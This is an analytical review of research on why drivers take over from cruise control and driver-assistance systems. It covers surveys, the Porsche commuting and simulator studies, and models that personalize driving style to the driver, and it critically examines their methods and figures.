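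More than 40% of the people in that survey had experienced a feature intervening or stopping its task unnecessarily, for example by braking suddenly. When asked what they did afterwards, 7% said they had permanently disabled the feature, rising to 9% among people aged 18 to 28 and 16% among owners of expensive cars. If only people who had experienced this answered the second question, the 7% would be about 3% of the whole sample.

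This survey is useful because it links a bad experience to giving up a feature in the same person, although it relies on people's memories. It suggests that most drivers keep a feature after it has made a mistake. But it is a poor guide to voluntary takeovers, because sudden braking for no reason is frightening and may cause a crash, while a car that drives 5 km/h too slowly on a straight road is only annoying. That annoyance may happen every day, however, and the survey did not record how often the unnecessary interventions occurred.

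In the British survey, 21.3% of drivers disabled automatic emergency braking, and many complained that such systems were too aggressive, presumably meaning that they react too readily. The German magazine AUTO BILD's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto* also attributes lower acceptance to false alarms and reports that only 35% of drivers are "very satisfied" with their assistance systems. That sounds like the top answer on a scale, so many of the other 65% may be fairly satisfied.

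Some of these drivers may only want to turn a system off and have it stay off. The research company Innofact surveyed 500 Austrian drivers in April 2026 for AutoScout24's *Assistenzsysteme bei Fahrzeugen geliebt oder gehasst?* (2026), and two thirds wanted to decide for themselves whether assistance systems are permanently active. A permanent setting would satisfy them without the car having to learn anything.

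### What worries people who might buy a system

Each year, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety also asks a representative sample of about 2,000 US drivers about automation. It shows them a video explaining the levels and leaves out anyone who still doesn't understand them at all. In 2025, these shares of drivers were very or extremely concerned about each aspect of Level 2:

| Concern about Level 2 | Share of drivers |
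|---|---|
| Malfunction | 47.2% |
| Cost | 46.8% |
| Relying on it too much | 44.0% |
| Data privacy | 39.6% |
| Hacking | 36.0% |
| Lack of control over driving | 32.6% |
| Distraction | 30.1% |
| Confusion about how to use it | 24.9% |

The list does not include driving style or how often the driver has to take over. The closest item is lack of control, a worry for about a third of drivers, but people can worry about this even if the car drives exactly as they do. The list also omits legal liability and job losses, so it cannot show how concern about these compares with concern about cost or malfunction.

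In the Delft interviews, some drivers preferred to drive themselves because they would be legally responsible if the car made a mistake. Some would feel responsible even if the law did not hold them liable. One said it would weigh on their conscience if the car hit a child while their hands were busy with something else. Matching the car's driving style to the driver's would do little to ease this concern.

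People outside the US also worry about reliability. CMR (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 car owners and prospective buyers in large Indian cities, and nearly 70% thought current systems do not perform reliably in Indian driving conditions. Poor road markings and unstructured traffic are a problem for every driver in India, whatever driving style they prefer.

Surveys about fully self-driving cars are less relevant because they concern a product most people have never used. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, 73% of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, but they may still be willing to use adaptive cruise control. BCG surveyed more than 9,000 consumers in ten countries and found that most were not ready for fully autonomous vehicles, but that 79% of drivers with access to autonomous-driving features considered them helpful.

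According to McKinsey's *Hands off*, 51% of car buyers could imagine switching to a fully autonomous car, including 32% who would do so only if they could still drive it manually. Most buyers open to such a car therefore want to be able to take over. Removing that option would put off many more buyers than having to take over often might.

### Whether attitudes predict purchases

American attitudes to Level 2 improved between 2019 and 2025. More drivers trusted it to make a crash less likely, and all eight concerns declined. More people also chose it as the level they would be most comfortable owning, though the share ranged only from 20% to 26% across the years. Takeovers may have become rarer in that time, but the survey did not measure them. More cars also came with these systems, so drivers had more chances to get used to them.

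The survey asked which level people would prefer "if cost were no barrier". This is a reasonable way to find out what people like, but it excludes cost, one of their two biggest concerns, so the answers poorly predict what they will buy.

Individual preferences also change a lot. 316 drivers answered the survey in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Of those who first chose Level 2, only 53% chose it again. Nearly half of those who first wanted no automation later chose a higher level, and 57% of those who first wanted full automation later chose a lower one. The foundation sees a shift towards moderate levels. Some of this shift would happen even if people answered at random, because drivers who start at either end of the scale can move in only one direction.

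Questions about money have similar problems. Koster and colleagues report that over 55% of recent buyers agreed they would pay a premium for a car with the latest driver assistance. Respondents did not have to spend anything, and the statement they rated did not name a price. The figure is also an average that gives each of the seven countries equal weight, and Chinese buyers were much keener than the others. Koster and colleagues work for a consultancy that advises carmakers and for Bosch, which sells driver-assistance systems, so both companies benefit if manufacturers believe that demand is high.

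People who already own a system are also an unrepresentative sample for studying barriers to buying one, because they chose a car that had it or at least did not mind. Anyone who took a test drive, disliked how the car braked and bought a different model is missing from the sample. A survey of owners would underestimate how much driving style affects sales if many people did this, but overestimate it if most non-buyers were put off by the price.

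### What sales and subscription figures can show

Buying a car reveals little about what someone thinks of its cruise control, because the system often comes with the car. In a 2023 survey by Reagan and colleagues, which the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety summarizes, 31% of new-car buyers had considered only cars with crash avoidance technology, but 49% said it had little or no influence on their choice. These questions were about safety features, and comfort features may matter more or less. The number of cars sold with a system mostly measures how many cars manufacturers fit it to.

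In the foundation's own survey, 8% of new-car buyers and 12% of used-car buyers were unsure whether their car had adaptive cruise control. Sellers had mentioned the feature to 66% of people who bought a new car with it and 52% of those who bought a used one. On a true-or-false test about how it works, buyers got about 65% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Explaining the system better would probably be cheaper than personalizing it, and might do more for people who have never switched it on.

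Subscriptions are more informative, because the driver has to decide repeatedly whether the system is worth the money. Even so, a low subscription rate may reflect dislike of subscriptions rather than of the system. Most people in the seven-country survey preferred to pay for driver assistance once, as part of the price of the car. Younger people and those who had financed their cars were more open to monthly fees. Owners of expensive cars were more likely to feel they had overpaid for their assistance features (36%, compared with 14% of owners of cheap cars).

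To find out whether uptake rises as interventions become rarer, researchers would need subscription, renewal and cancellation rates for the same cars whose interventions they count. Even if interventions fell and subscriptions rose in the same year, the new subscriptions could be due to a price cut, a free trial or a software update that let the system drive on more roads. In China, a mandatory safety standard for combined driver-assistance systems takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to China Daily's *Survey reveals smart mobility trust gap* (2026). It defines what the systems may do and calls for more user training, either of which could change sales without any change in how the cars drive.

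Cancellations can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose that a system has 100 subscribers who all drive the same distance. Half of them intervene 10 times per 100 km and the other half twice, which gives an average of 6. If 30 of the frequent interveners cancel, the new average is

(20 × 10 + 50 × 2) / 70 ≈ 4.3

The intervention frequency has fallen by 29%, although the system is no better and 30% of the customers have left. A free trial could raise the frequency by bringing in newcomers who take over often because they are still unsure what the car can do. Average interventions per kilometre are therefore misleading unless they come from the same drivers throughout.

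### Linking a driver's takeovers to what the driver does later

The most direct test would follow individual drivers and record how often they take over and whether they later cancel, renew or buy the system again. The two AAA Foundation surveys, the seven-country survey and the Delft interviews did not do this. The American survey that 316 drivers answered twice came closest, but the researchers knew only which level of automation those drivers preferred, not how often they took over, if they had a system.

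Such a study would need far more people than the 17 Porsche commuters. If 10% of drivers who rarely intervene cancel within a year, compared with 20% of those who intervene often, researchers would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A manufacturer that sells subscriptions and already records interventions could probably run the study with its existing data.

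A study would have to count takeovers per kilometre driven with the system on. For example, an enthusiast who drives 1,000 km a month with the system and takes over every 20 km will take over 50 times a month. A reluctant user who drives 50 km a month with it and takes over every 5 km will take over only 10 times, even though that is four times as often per kilometre. A study that compared monthly totals might wrongly conclude that takeovers make people more loyal.

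As with satisfaction, the route could explain a link between takeovers and renewals, since city drivers take over more often and get less out of a system designed for motorways. The manufacturer could avoid this problem by giving a randomly chosen half of its subscribers an update that changes only the driving style, keeping the price the same for everyone, and comparing how many in each half renew.

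## Whether a driver's preferences can be predicted from recorded driving

Before changing any cars, a manufacturer can look for offline evidence that personalization would work by checking whether a rule or model predicts what each driver did in recorded drives. On the Porsche commutes, most preference interventions happened at places where the driver intervened on most passes, so a car could predict many of them on roads the driver uses regularly. Models that copy a person's whole way of driving have done less well. Neither result shows that personalization would reduce takeovers, because none of these studies measured how often people took over in an adapted car.

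### Intervention rates on the Porsche commutes

Schwager used the commuting data to determine which changes to the cruise control would suit which drivers. Schwager analyzed preference interventions at six kinds of place: straight roads, increases and decreases in the speed limit, roundabouts, curves, and turns at junctions. For each kind, Schwager calculated separate intervention rates for speeding up and slowing down. An intervention rate is the share of possible passes on which the driver intervened. If a driver accelerates on two of four passes through a curve and brakes on another, the rates are 50% for speeding up and 25% for slowing down.

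Two passes belong to the same place if they are within about 100 m of each other (1 km on straight roads) and the car was travelling in the same direction. At roundabouts and junctions, the car must also have entered and left by the same roads.

Pooling the passes in different ways gives the evidence for four possible adjustments:

| Adjustment | Passes pooled | Example |
|---|---|---|
| For everyone, everywhere | All drivers, all places of one kind | Take every roundabout faster |
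| For one driver, everywhere | One driver, all places of one kind | Take every roundabout faster when Anna drives |
| For everyone, at one place | All drivers, one place | Raise the speed for one badly mapped curve |
| For one driver, at one place | One driver, one place | Take one roundabout on Anna's commute faster |

Schwager recommends an adjustment if the rate is close to 100% and considers it unnecessary if the rate is close to zero. At rates in between, people are too inconsistent for that adjustment, and Schwager tries a narrower one.

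### Adjustments for everyone

These are the rates for all 17 drivers together:

| Kind of place | Sped up | Slowed down | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabouts | 66.3% | 1.4% | 362 |
| Straight roads | 34.2% | 3.2% | 2,463 |
| Speed limit increases | 27.0% | 0% | 1,028 |
| Speed limit decreases | 19.7% | 0% | 956 |
| Turns | 17.8% | 12.3% | 528 |
| Curves | 15.9% | 3.0% | 807 |

Schwager rejects a general change to the system because no rate is close to 100%, but a change could reduce interventions without a rate that high. In roundabouts, drivers sped up on about 240 passes, slowed down on 5 and left the system alone on 117. A slightly faster setting for everyone would reduce interventions if it prevented more accelerating than it caused braking. On the 117 passes without an intervention, some drivers may have liked the speed, while others may have tolerated a car that was a little slow.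 The rates alone are not enough to determine how much faster the car should go.

Turns are a better argument for personalization because the two rates are close there, so a change in either direction would suit some drivers and annoy others.

### Adjustments for one driver

Few drivers were consistent across all places of one kind. Four sped up on at least 90% of their passes through roundabouts, and nobody reached 90% at any other kind of place. Lowering the threshold to 80% adds three drivers for roundabouts, but at most two qualify for any other kind of place. One driver who qualified for turns sped up in 80.6% of them but braked in 12.9%, so a car that took every turn faster would sometimes speed up where this driver would brake.

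The drivers differed a lot. On straight roads, one driver sped up on 88.5% of 87 passes, another sped up on 10.9% of 330, and a third slowed down on 39% of 154. Their routes also differed, but that probably doesn't explain all of the variation.

Schwager cites a Friedman test (p ≈ 10⁻⁹) as evidence of individual differences, but the test detects tendencies that drivers share. It ranks ten combinations of place and direction within each driver, and a significant result means that drivers in general do some things more than others, such as speeding up in roundabouts more than slowing down in curves. The reported effect size, a Kendall's W of 0.39, measures how much the drivers agree. The individual rates are therefore much better evidence for personalization.

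### Adjustments at one place

The drivers' commutes rarely overlapped, so they cannot show whether everyone wants the same change at a given place. Of the places, 77% had only one driver, and just 31 had five or more. At one roundabout, five drivers sped up on 93.75% of their combined passes. The cause might be a map error or a speed that nobody likes, but Schwager reasonably considers five people too few to change the map for all customers.

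The final analysis treats each driver and place as a pair. Of 2,301 pairs, 1,185 had at least three usable passes. Schwager counted a pair as needing a change if the driver intervened in the same direction on at least two thirds of the passes, and as needing no change if the driver did so on at most a quarter. By this standard, 29.2% of the pairs needed a change, 59.2% needed none and 11.6% were inconsistent. The share needing a change was again much higher at roundabouts, at 70.4%.

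The share of places where interventions indicated a need for change also varied greatly between drivers. It was 87.5% of 40 places for one driver and 3.7% of 164 for another. Personalization would therefore change how the car drives considerably for some people and hardly at all for others.

These thresholds are lenient. About 40% of the pairs had exactly three passes, so two interventions were enough for them to count as consistent. The exact 95% confidence interval for two interventions in three passes is 9% to 99%, which is little help in predicting what the driver will do next month. Schwager set the upper threshold low because people intervene less on their first drive and often tolerate small annoyances. For customers' cars, Schwager recommends stricter thresholds and more data.

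Still, chance does not explain the whole pattern. One driver sped up on 47% of passes on straight roads. If this driver had decided at random on every pass, at least 37% of the places would have looked inconsistent:

| Passes | Inconsistent if the driver intervened on | Probability at a 47% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 2 | 37% |
| 5 | 2 or 3 | 62% |

Only 22% of this driver's 73 places on straight roads were inconsistent. The driver seems to have wanted to go faster on some of these roads and been content with the speed on others. A single setting for straight roads would not account for this difference, even if the car had learned that setting from this driver alone.

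### How many interventions a car could prevent

Drivers made 1,500 preference interventions at the 1,185 pairs, and 84.13% of those interventions were at places that called for a change. That is about 1,262 interventions, or 38% of all 3,347 in the study. Without those 1,262, drivers would have intervened once every 160 seconds instead of every 100.

This is an upper bound for the places Schwager could analyse. It assumes that the adapted car would satisfy the driver on every pass, including those where the driver had left the original system alone. It also uses the same recordings to find the consistent places and to count the prevented interventions. A car that waited for three passes before adapting would have prevented no interventions at places the driver passed only three times that week.

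The learning period would matter less over months of commuting, and more data would reveal preferences at some of the places Schwager had to leave out. But a car that learns place by place would have no data on roads its driver has never used, so it would help least on unfamiliar routes, such as holiday trips. One set of preferences applied to a driver on every road would work there, but few drivers were consistent enough for that.

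Schwager could have made the estimate more realistic by using the first four days to find the consistent places, then counting the interventions there on the fifth. This would test a prediction, although the evidence would still be offline.

### Recognising why a driver intervened

The Porsche drivers dictated their reasons for intervening, but few customers would do that for long, so Schwager trained a classifier to infer the reason from the car's data. The classifier has to distinguish interventions the car should learn from, such as accelerating through a curve, from those it should ignore, such as braking for a red light. Corrections of a wrong speed limit belong in the first group because the car can store the right speed for that place.

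The data consisted of 3,195 pedal interventions in 29 categories. Schwager left out changes to the set speed because all but the accidental ones were worth learning from. For each intervention, the classifier received 20 signals, including speed, pedal use, the speed limit and the distance to the nearest roundabout, turn or traffic light. The best of three methods, ROCKET, slides thousands of short random patterns along these signals, measures how well each matches, and combines the measurements in a weighted sum.

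Schwager reports accuracy as an F1 score, which is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of interventions given a label that belong in that category, and recall is the share of a category's interventions that the classifier finds. ROCKET scored 92.1% at deciding whether an intervention was worth learning from and 77.7% at choosing among all 29 categories. A simple rule that learns from every accelerator press and ignores every use of the brake scores 75.1% on the first task.

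Based on the results for each category, the classifier recognised about 98% of the 1,745 interventions in which drivers wanted to go faster or keep their speed for longer, but only 61% of the 161 in which they wanted to go slower. When drivers slowed down for a turn out of preference, it misclassified 34% of cases as braking for traffic. The two can look identical in the data because the signals describe the vehicle ahead but not crossing traffic. A car that relied on this classifier would learn to speed up more readily than to slow down, which is more dangerous than the reverse.

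Schwager points out that repeated passes would filter out some errors, because a driver is unlikely to make the same accidental intervention at the same place every day. More passes won't correct systematic errors, such as when a driver prefers to take a junction slowly and the classifier always labels the slowing as a response to traffic.

The scores may also be somewhat too high. Schwager tested the classifier on interventions it had not seen in training, but does not describe holding out all the data from any one driver or drive. Three presses in the same roundabout counted as three examples, so some could be in the training data and others in the test data. Testing on drivers who were not in the training data would better show how well the classifier would work for new customers.

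### Models that copy a driver

In most research on personalized speed control, researchers instead record someone driving by hand, fit a model to the recording, and check how closely the model reproduces it. They usually replay the recorded motion of the vehicle ahead and calculate the model's error in speed, acceleration or distance. Schwager notes that many call the error low without comparing it with any other model's.

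Schwager describes how Lefèvre, Carvalho and Borrelli (2016) trained two models for each of five drivers, one on that driver's own data and one on the other four drivers' data. The personal model imitated the driver better, which shows that the recordings contained something specific to each driver. A low error alone would not have shown this. But when they first tried their system in a real car, drivers with an aggressive style often wanted it to drive more defensively, as in several of the experiments on preferred style.

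*Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* (Xu, Adouane and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained partly on a driver's interventions. One experienced driver made three round trips on a French motorway: one with adaptive cruise control and no overriding allowed, one driving manually, and one with cruise control that the driver could override with the accelerator. The researchers trained the model on 88 manual overtakes and 52 in which the driver overrode the system. The model uses the situation just before an overtake to select one of three typical acceleration patterns, which it then refines.

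For the overrides in the test data, the predicted acceleration had a correlation of 0.80 with the driver's own. The model chose the right pattern in 25 of the test overtakes (89%), but there were only 28 of these, a fifth of the 140 in total. Because the study had only one driver, it cannot show that the model learned anything personal. Another driver stuck behind a lorry might accelerate in much the same way. Xu and colleagues plan to collect data from more drivers and have begun a simulator study in which the model's output affects the drive.

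The data show a problem with copying manual driving. In 61 of the 88 manual overtakes, the driver barely accelerated, typically because they were already approaching fast enough to pass. The same was true of only 3 of the 52 overrides. Before an override, the cruise control had usually left the car close behind a slower vehicle. A model trained only on the manual overtakes would have few examples of the situation that leads this driver to intervene.

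### Three driving styles in StyleDrive

Newer work uses end-to-end models, which turn camera images and other sensor data directly into a planned path. *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for personalizing these models, built from nearly 30,000 scenes of real driving in Singapore and the US. Rules about speed, acceleration and distance produced one label for each scene, and an AI model produced another from the video. The final label was "aggressive" if either label was aggressive, "conservative" only if both were conservative, and "normal" otherwise.

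The labels describe scenes rather than drivers, so someone who drives normally on Monday and aggressively on Tuesday gets two labels, and the labels don't show which style is typical of that person.

Hao and colleagues scored each model's planned path for safety, progress and comfort, adjusting some of the standards to the label. For example, they allowed 20% more acceleration in aggressive scenes and 20% less in conservative ones. Three of the four models they tested scored higher when they received the label as an extra input. The best was DiffusionDrive, which they also tested with the same label in every scene:

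| Label given to DiffusionDrive | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 79.33 |
| The scene's own label | 84.10 |
| Always "conservative" | 83.90 |
| Always "normal" | 83.52 |
| Always "aggressive" | 83.04 |

A model that always received the label "conservative" kept 96% of the improvement, so most of the gain must come from something other than choosing the right style for the scene, such as the changes to the model or its training. Hao and colleagues take the second row as support for their labels, since the right label gave the best result.

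The test also gives the model information that a real car would not have. The labels are based partly on how fast and how sharply the person drove in the same scene where the model has to predict their path, so labeling the driver aggressive reveals part of the answer. A personalized car would have to infer the style from earlier drives, which Hao and colleagues describe as an open problem.

### Fifty drivers in Person2Drive

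Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 55 hours of driving by 50 people for Person2Drive, the dataset in *Driving Like Yourself*. Each person drove the same four one-kilometre routes in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, repeating two of the routes eight times each and the other two twice. These repeated drives make it possible to check whether a person's drives resemble each other more than they resemble other people's. *Drive My Way* (2026) has a smaller simulator dataset of 30 drivers in 20 scenarios, with a questionnaire about each person's background and driving habits.

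Dong and colleagues describe each drive with ten numbers, chosen because they vary most between people. They then compare two sets of drives using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If each drive is a point, two sets of drives form two clouds, and MMD measures how far apart the clouds are. It starts from a similarity between two points, which is 1 if they coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart:

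MMD² = average similarity within cloud A + average similarity within cloud B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If the clouds overlap completely, the terms cancel and MMD is zero. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each cloud but 0.7 between them, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.2, and MMD is about 0.45. Dong and colleagues convert MMD into a score of 1 / (1 + MMD), which is 0.69 in this example. A score of 1 means the styles are identical.

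Drives by the same person scored 0.941 on average, and drives by different people scored 0.681. This is good evidence that people have recognisable driving habits, at least when they repeat the same short route in a simulator. The case for personalization depends partly on such habits.

Getting a model to adopt those habits proved much harder. Dong and colleagues adjusted the last part of DiffusionDrive for each driver, which raised the average similarity between the model and its driver from 0.6652 to 0.6800. The improvement was statistically significant and occurred for most drivers, but the personalized model was only about as similar to its driver as a different person would be. It closed roughly 5% of the gap between the original model's score and 0.941, the drivers' similarity to themselves. In a separate comparison of training methods, the same approach scored 0.7055, still far below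 0.941.

In Dong and colleagues' preference study of 50 participants, 76% preferred the personalized version on one route and 72% on another. The adjustment also raised the model's general driving score, which does not measure personal style, from 58 to 70 on these routes. Participants may therefore have preferred the personalized version because it drove better, not because it drove more like them. Also showing each participant a version trained on somebody else's driving could separate the two explanations.

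### Why resemblance does not guarantee fewer takeovers

Even a much closer copy might not reduce takeovers. Many people want a car that drives more defensively than they do, so a perfect copy could make them brake. An average error also hides the moments that matter. Suppose two models predict a driver's preferred speed in ten curves, and the driver intervenes whenever the car is more than 5 km/h off:

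| Model | Error in each curve | Average error | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 km/h in all ten | 3 km/h | 0 |
| B | 0 in eight, 10 km/h in two | 2 km/h | 2 |

Model B resembles the driver more closely on average but causes more interventions.

Replayed recordings also do not show what happens after a model drives differently from the person. If the model brakes later, the car ends up closer to the vehicle ahead, in a situation the recording does not contain. In StyleDrive, the surrounding traffic follows its recorded path whatever the model does. Dong and colleagues avoided this limitation by letting the model drive in a simulator, but they did not count takeovers.

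### One better system for everyone

A manufacturer could instead use takeovers to improve the same system for all its customers. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used them to improve TakeVLA, a model that receives camera images and instructions, describes its next action in words, and then plans a path. The takeovers came from a rule-based program with perfect knowledge of the simulated traffic, rather than from human drivers. The program took over for two and a half seconds if the model failed to slow down behind another vehicle, was about to crash, or got stuck waiting to change lanes.

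The model then trained on what the program did. It also trained on the second before each takeover, learning to give early warnings such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". Finally, it trained in reconstructions of the same scenes, with rewards for avoiding collisions and staying close to the program's path. The researchers repeated the whole process three times.

On 220 test routes, the driving score rose from 84.79 to 89.72 out of 100, and the share of routes completed in time without a violation rose from 65% to 74%. Average time-to-collision increased by about 12%. These gains are substantial, and unlike the StyleDrive scores, they come from a simulation in which the model's actions affected what happened next.

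Gao and colleagues did not report whether the program had to take over less often, and their triggers do not account for personal preference. For example, a car going round an empty roundabout at a safe but tedious speed would not set them off. TakeVLA is therefore evidence that takeover data can help with mandatory takeovers, but it does not show whether the data can help with voluntary ones.

Making the system more capable could matter about as much as personalizing it. On the Porsche commutes, situations outside the operational design domain and wrong input data caused 1,199 interventions, or 36% of the total. Reducing these would take a more capable system rather than a personalized one, and every customer would benefit from the same improvement. Personalization at individual places might prevent 38% of interventions.

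General training could also remove some preference interventions if it included real drivers' takeovers. A model trained on the Porsche data would probably learn to take roundabouts faster, since almost nobody slowed down in them. To see what personalization adds, researchers could use the design of Lefèvre and co-authors, training one model on a person's own takeovers and another on everyone else's, then checking which better predicts that person's next intervention.

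## Tests in which drivers use a system adapted to them

Leaving aside cars that take spoken instructions, very few researchers have adapted a system to a driver and then had the same driver use it. The largest such test is a simulator study at Porsche with 43 people. When drivers used a cruise control that learned from their interventions, they spent less than half as much of the driving time intervening as they did with the standard one, and most were more satisfied. But most of the drop came from reusing speeds that drivers had set on an earlier drive, and everyone tried the standard system first. The study is good evidence that drivers like a car that reuses their corrections on a familiar road, but much weaker evidence that the system would suit them on other roads.

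### Two earlier tests

The only earlier road test that Schwager found is in *An Adaptive Longitudinal Driving Assistance System Based on Driver Characteristics* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2013). They used recordings of people following other vehicles in real traffic to build a system that combined adaptive cruise control with collision warnings. The cruise control updated its settings whenever the driver drove by hand and used the latest ones when the driver switched it on. In a field test on highways, drivers braked to correct it less often than they did with a standard cruise control.

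Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that drivers would find the system more acceptable. But a car that simply keeps a longer gap also gives drivers less reason to brake, and perhaps more reason to accelerate. The drivers' answers to a questionnaire might have shown whether they found the system more acceptable, but Schwager notes that the researchers published neither those answers nor the number of drivers.

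The other test is by Guo and Jia (2023), in *Bilateral Adaptation of Longitudinal Control of Automated Vehicles and Human Drivers*. Their system learned from interventions, which makes it closer to the Porsche one. Two people, one aggressive driver and one conservative, followed another vehicle in a moving simulator and used the pedals whenever they disliked what the car was doing. The system picks its acceleration by minimizing a cost:

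cost = sum of weight × (actual value − target value)²

The sum covers four quantities, including the car's acceleration and how fast it is closing in on the vehicle ahead. After each drive, the researchers searched for the weights and targets that best reproduced the driver's interventions. After two updates, neither driver intervened.

The system also used warnings to train the drivers. An unsafe intervention set off a red light and a siren, and an inefficient one set off a yellow light and a gentle beep. Guo and Jia wanted drivers to give up bad habits, and planned to repeat the process until interventions had fallen to zero or close to it. The two drivers may have stopped intervening because the car suited them, because they were tired of the siren, or both. A fair test of personalization would need a second group that received the warnings while the car's driving stayed the same.

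### How the Porsche system learns from a pedal press

Porsche's predictive cruise control follows a speed profile, which is a planned speed for every point on the road. Schwager and colleagues wrote an algorithm that changes this profile after each drive wherever the driver intervened. It does not copy what the driver did, because people press the pedal some distance after the point where the speed annoyed them, and they tend to press harder than necessary when annoyed.

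Suppose that a driver going about 90 km/h presses the accelerator 1,000 m into the route and releases it at 1,100 m. The algorithm then takes five steps:

1. It stretches the intervention backwards by half its length, so that it starts at 950 m and still ends at 1,100 m. The start can move back by at most three seconds of driving, or 75 m at this speed, so that a long press doesn't overwrite too much of the road before it.
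2. It removes the jump this creates. If the car was doing 94 km/h at 950 m but the driver's press began at 90, the stretched version would start 4 km/h too low. The algorithm adds 4 km/h at the start, 2 halfway through and nothing at the end.
3. It averages the result with the system's own profile. This includes the stretch after the press, where the car was returning to its planned speed.
4. It smooths the average with a filter that fits a short parabola around each point.
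5. It uses the new profile on the next drive, and repeats the process if the driver intervenes again.

In symbols, the first step moves each point *d* of an intervention that ends at *e* to

d′ = d − 0.5 × (e − d)

Stretching could be dangerous just before a sharp bend because it might overwrite necessary braking. The algorithm therefore checks whether the speed profile dips in the section it is about to overwrite. It measures the depth of the dip from the lower of the speeds on either side and divides it by the length of the section. A dip of 5 km/h over 100 m gives 0.05 km/h per metre, which cuts the factor from 0.5 to 0.25. At 0.1 or more, there is no stretching. This protects the approach to the bend, but if a driver accelerates through the bend itself, averaging still raises the speed there.

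Schwager assumes that people change the set speed more deliberately, so the algorithm copies these changes in full. It also merges lever movements less than two seconds apart. If the driver changes the set speed within four seconds of entering a section with a new speed limit, the algorithm applies the change to the whole section.

Schwager applied the algorithm to a catalogue of typical interventions and adjusted it until the resulting profiles seemed reasonable. The factor of 0.5 has no further justification. A recording shows where and in which direction the driver intervened, but there is no correct profile to compare the result with.

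### Why a few updates may not end interventions

Averaging makes the system cautious, but it also makes it slow to learn. Take a driver who wants to do 100 km/h on a stretch where the system does 80, and who accelerates to exactly 100 on every drive. Ignoring the smoothing, each update halves the gap:

| Updates | Car's speed | Gap to what the driver wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 km/h | 20 km/h |
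| 1 | 90 km/h | 10 km/h |
| 2 | 95 km/h | 5 km/h |
| 3 | 97.5 km/h | 2.5 km/h |

A driver who tolerates a gap of 5 km/h would stop intervening after two updates, but one who tolerates only 3 km/h would need a third. Until then, each would probably press the pedal along the same stretch on every drive, only more gently. The intervention time share could therefore stay the same for several drives and then suddenly fall to zero, even though the car had improved with each update.

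The system learns faster if drivers overreact, as Schwager and colleagues expect. Suppose the car drives at 80 and the driver wants 100. If the driver accelerates to 120, the average is 100 after one drive. But if they accelerate to 110 each time, the car does 95 after the first update and 102.5 after the second, which is slightly too fast. The best amount of averaging depends on how much a person overreacts, which may vary between drivers as much as their preferred speed does.

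### The simulator study

Schwager recruited 46 Porsche employees who regularly used driver assistance, drawn from all departments. Two felt unwell in the simulator and one had technical problems, which left 29 men and 14 women, none older than 60. The simulator was a full car cabin on a moving platform surrounded by screens.

The route was a winding 4.5 km country road that took about three and a half minutes to drive. Most of it had a speed limit of 80 or 100 km/h, with slower sections on a bridge and in a village. There was no other traffic, and the car steered itself, so that people could concentrate on speed. The platform could not turn far enough for roundabouts or junctions, so the route had none. This is a limitation, because the Porsche commuters intervened most consistently at roundabouts.

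After two practice drives, participants used "system A", the standard cruise control, for two drives on which they could intervene and one on which they could not. They then filled in a questionnaire. The researchers used the interventions from the second system A drive to adapt "system B", which participants tried in the same way. The car updated its profile again after each drive, for a total of three updates by the last one. A session took about an hour and a quarter.

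| Average across 43 participants | Standard system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention time share, any kind | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Intervention time share, pedals | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Intervention time share, set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 4.16 |
| Satisfaction with the car's speeds (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Satisfaction with how often they had to intervene (1 to 5) | 3.14 | 4.23 |

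All of these differences are statistically significant. Based on the published tests, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 0.8 points for the rise in general satisfaction and 7 to 14 percentage points for the fall in pedal use. General satisfaction rose for 34 drivers, stayed the same for three and fell for six. The adaptive version's speeds were more popular than the system as a whole, and 40 of the 43 drivers preferred them.

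Schwager shows profiles for three participants, and they are quite different. One person braked in the curves, sped up early for higher limits and never touched the lever. Another went faster almost everywhere, using both the pedals and the lever. A third was satisfied with most of the road after one update, but kept accelerating at two places where the limit rose, as a driver would if the car was still speeding up too slowly. An average of the first two profiles would probably have suited neither driver, which is some evidence that the adaptation had to be individual, though the profiles cover only three of the 43 participants.

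Interventions dropped sharply after the first update, then rose slightly between the first and second drives with the adaptive system. They also rose slightly between the two drives with the standard system, and some participants explained that they had wanted to watch a new system before correcting it. This initial waiting could hide a real improvement from the second update. Two drives are too few to show whether interventions would eventually have stopped, levelled off or gradually risen again.

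### How much of the drop is memory

Set-speed changes count differently in the two versions. With the standard system, a changed set speed counts as an intervention for as long as it applies. With the adaptive system, only changes made on the current drive count, because the car has already stored the earlier ones.

A driver might prefer to go 85 km/h in an 80 km/h zone that takes up 40% of the drive. With the standard system, they would raise the set speed at the start of the zone, and their intervention time share would be 40%. On the next drive, the adaptive system would go 85 km/h by itself, and the share would be zero. The car would travel at the driver's preferred speed in both cases. The driver would be saved only a few flicks of a lever, but the measured reduction would be the same as if they had been saved 84 seconds with a foot on the pedal.

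In the published averages, drivers had only the pedals active for 14.9% of the time with the standard system (54.7 minus 39.8) and 10.6% with the adaptive one. The time with only a changed set speed fell much more, from 32.4% to 10.9%. Changes to the set speed account for about 70 to 85% of the total drop, depending on how one divides the time when both were active.

The drop is still real, because drivers don't have to repeat a correction that the car has stored. But achieving it takes very little learning, and a fixed offset from the speed limit might do nearly as well on this route. Schwager suggests testing a general offset for each driver, which would also work on roads the car has not driven before.

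The time drivers spent pressing the pedals fell by nearly half, which is better evidence for the algorithm because the car had to infer a new speed from a clumsy correction. Schwager and colleagues call this a lower intervention frequency, but they measured time and do not report the number of presses.

Repeating one short road also made the test easier for the system. Participants drove the route eight times in little more than an hour, so the speeds they wanted probably changed less between drives than they would over several weeks. On a real commute, traffic, rain or running late can change the speed a person wants at the same place.

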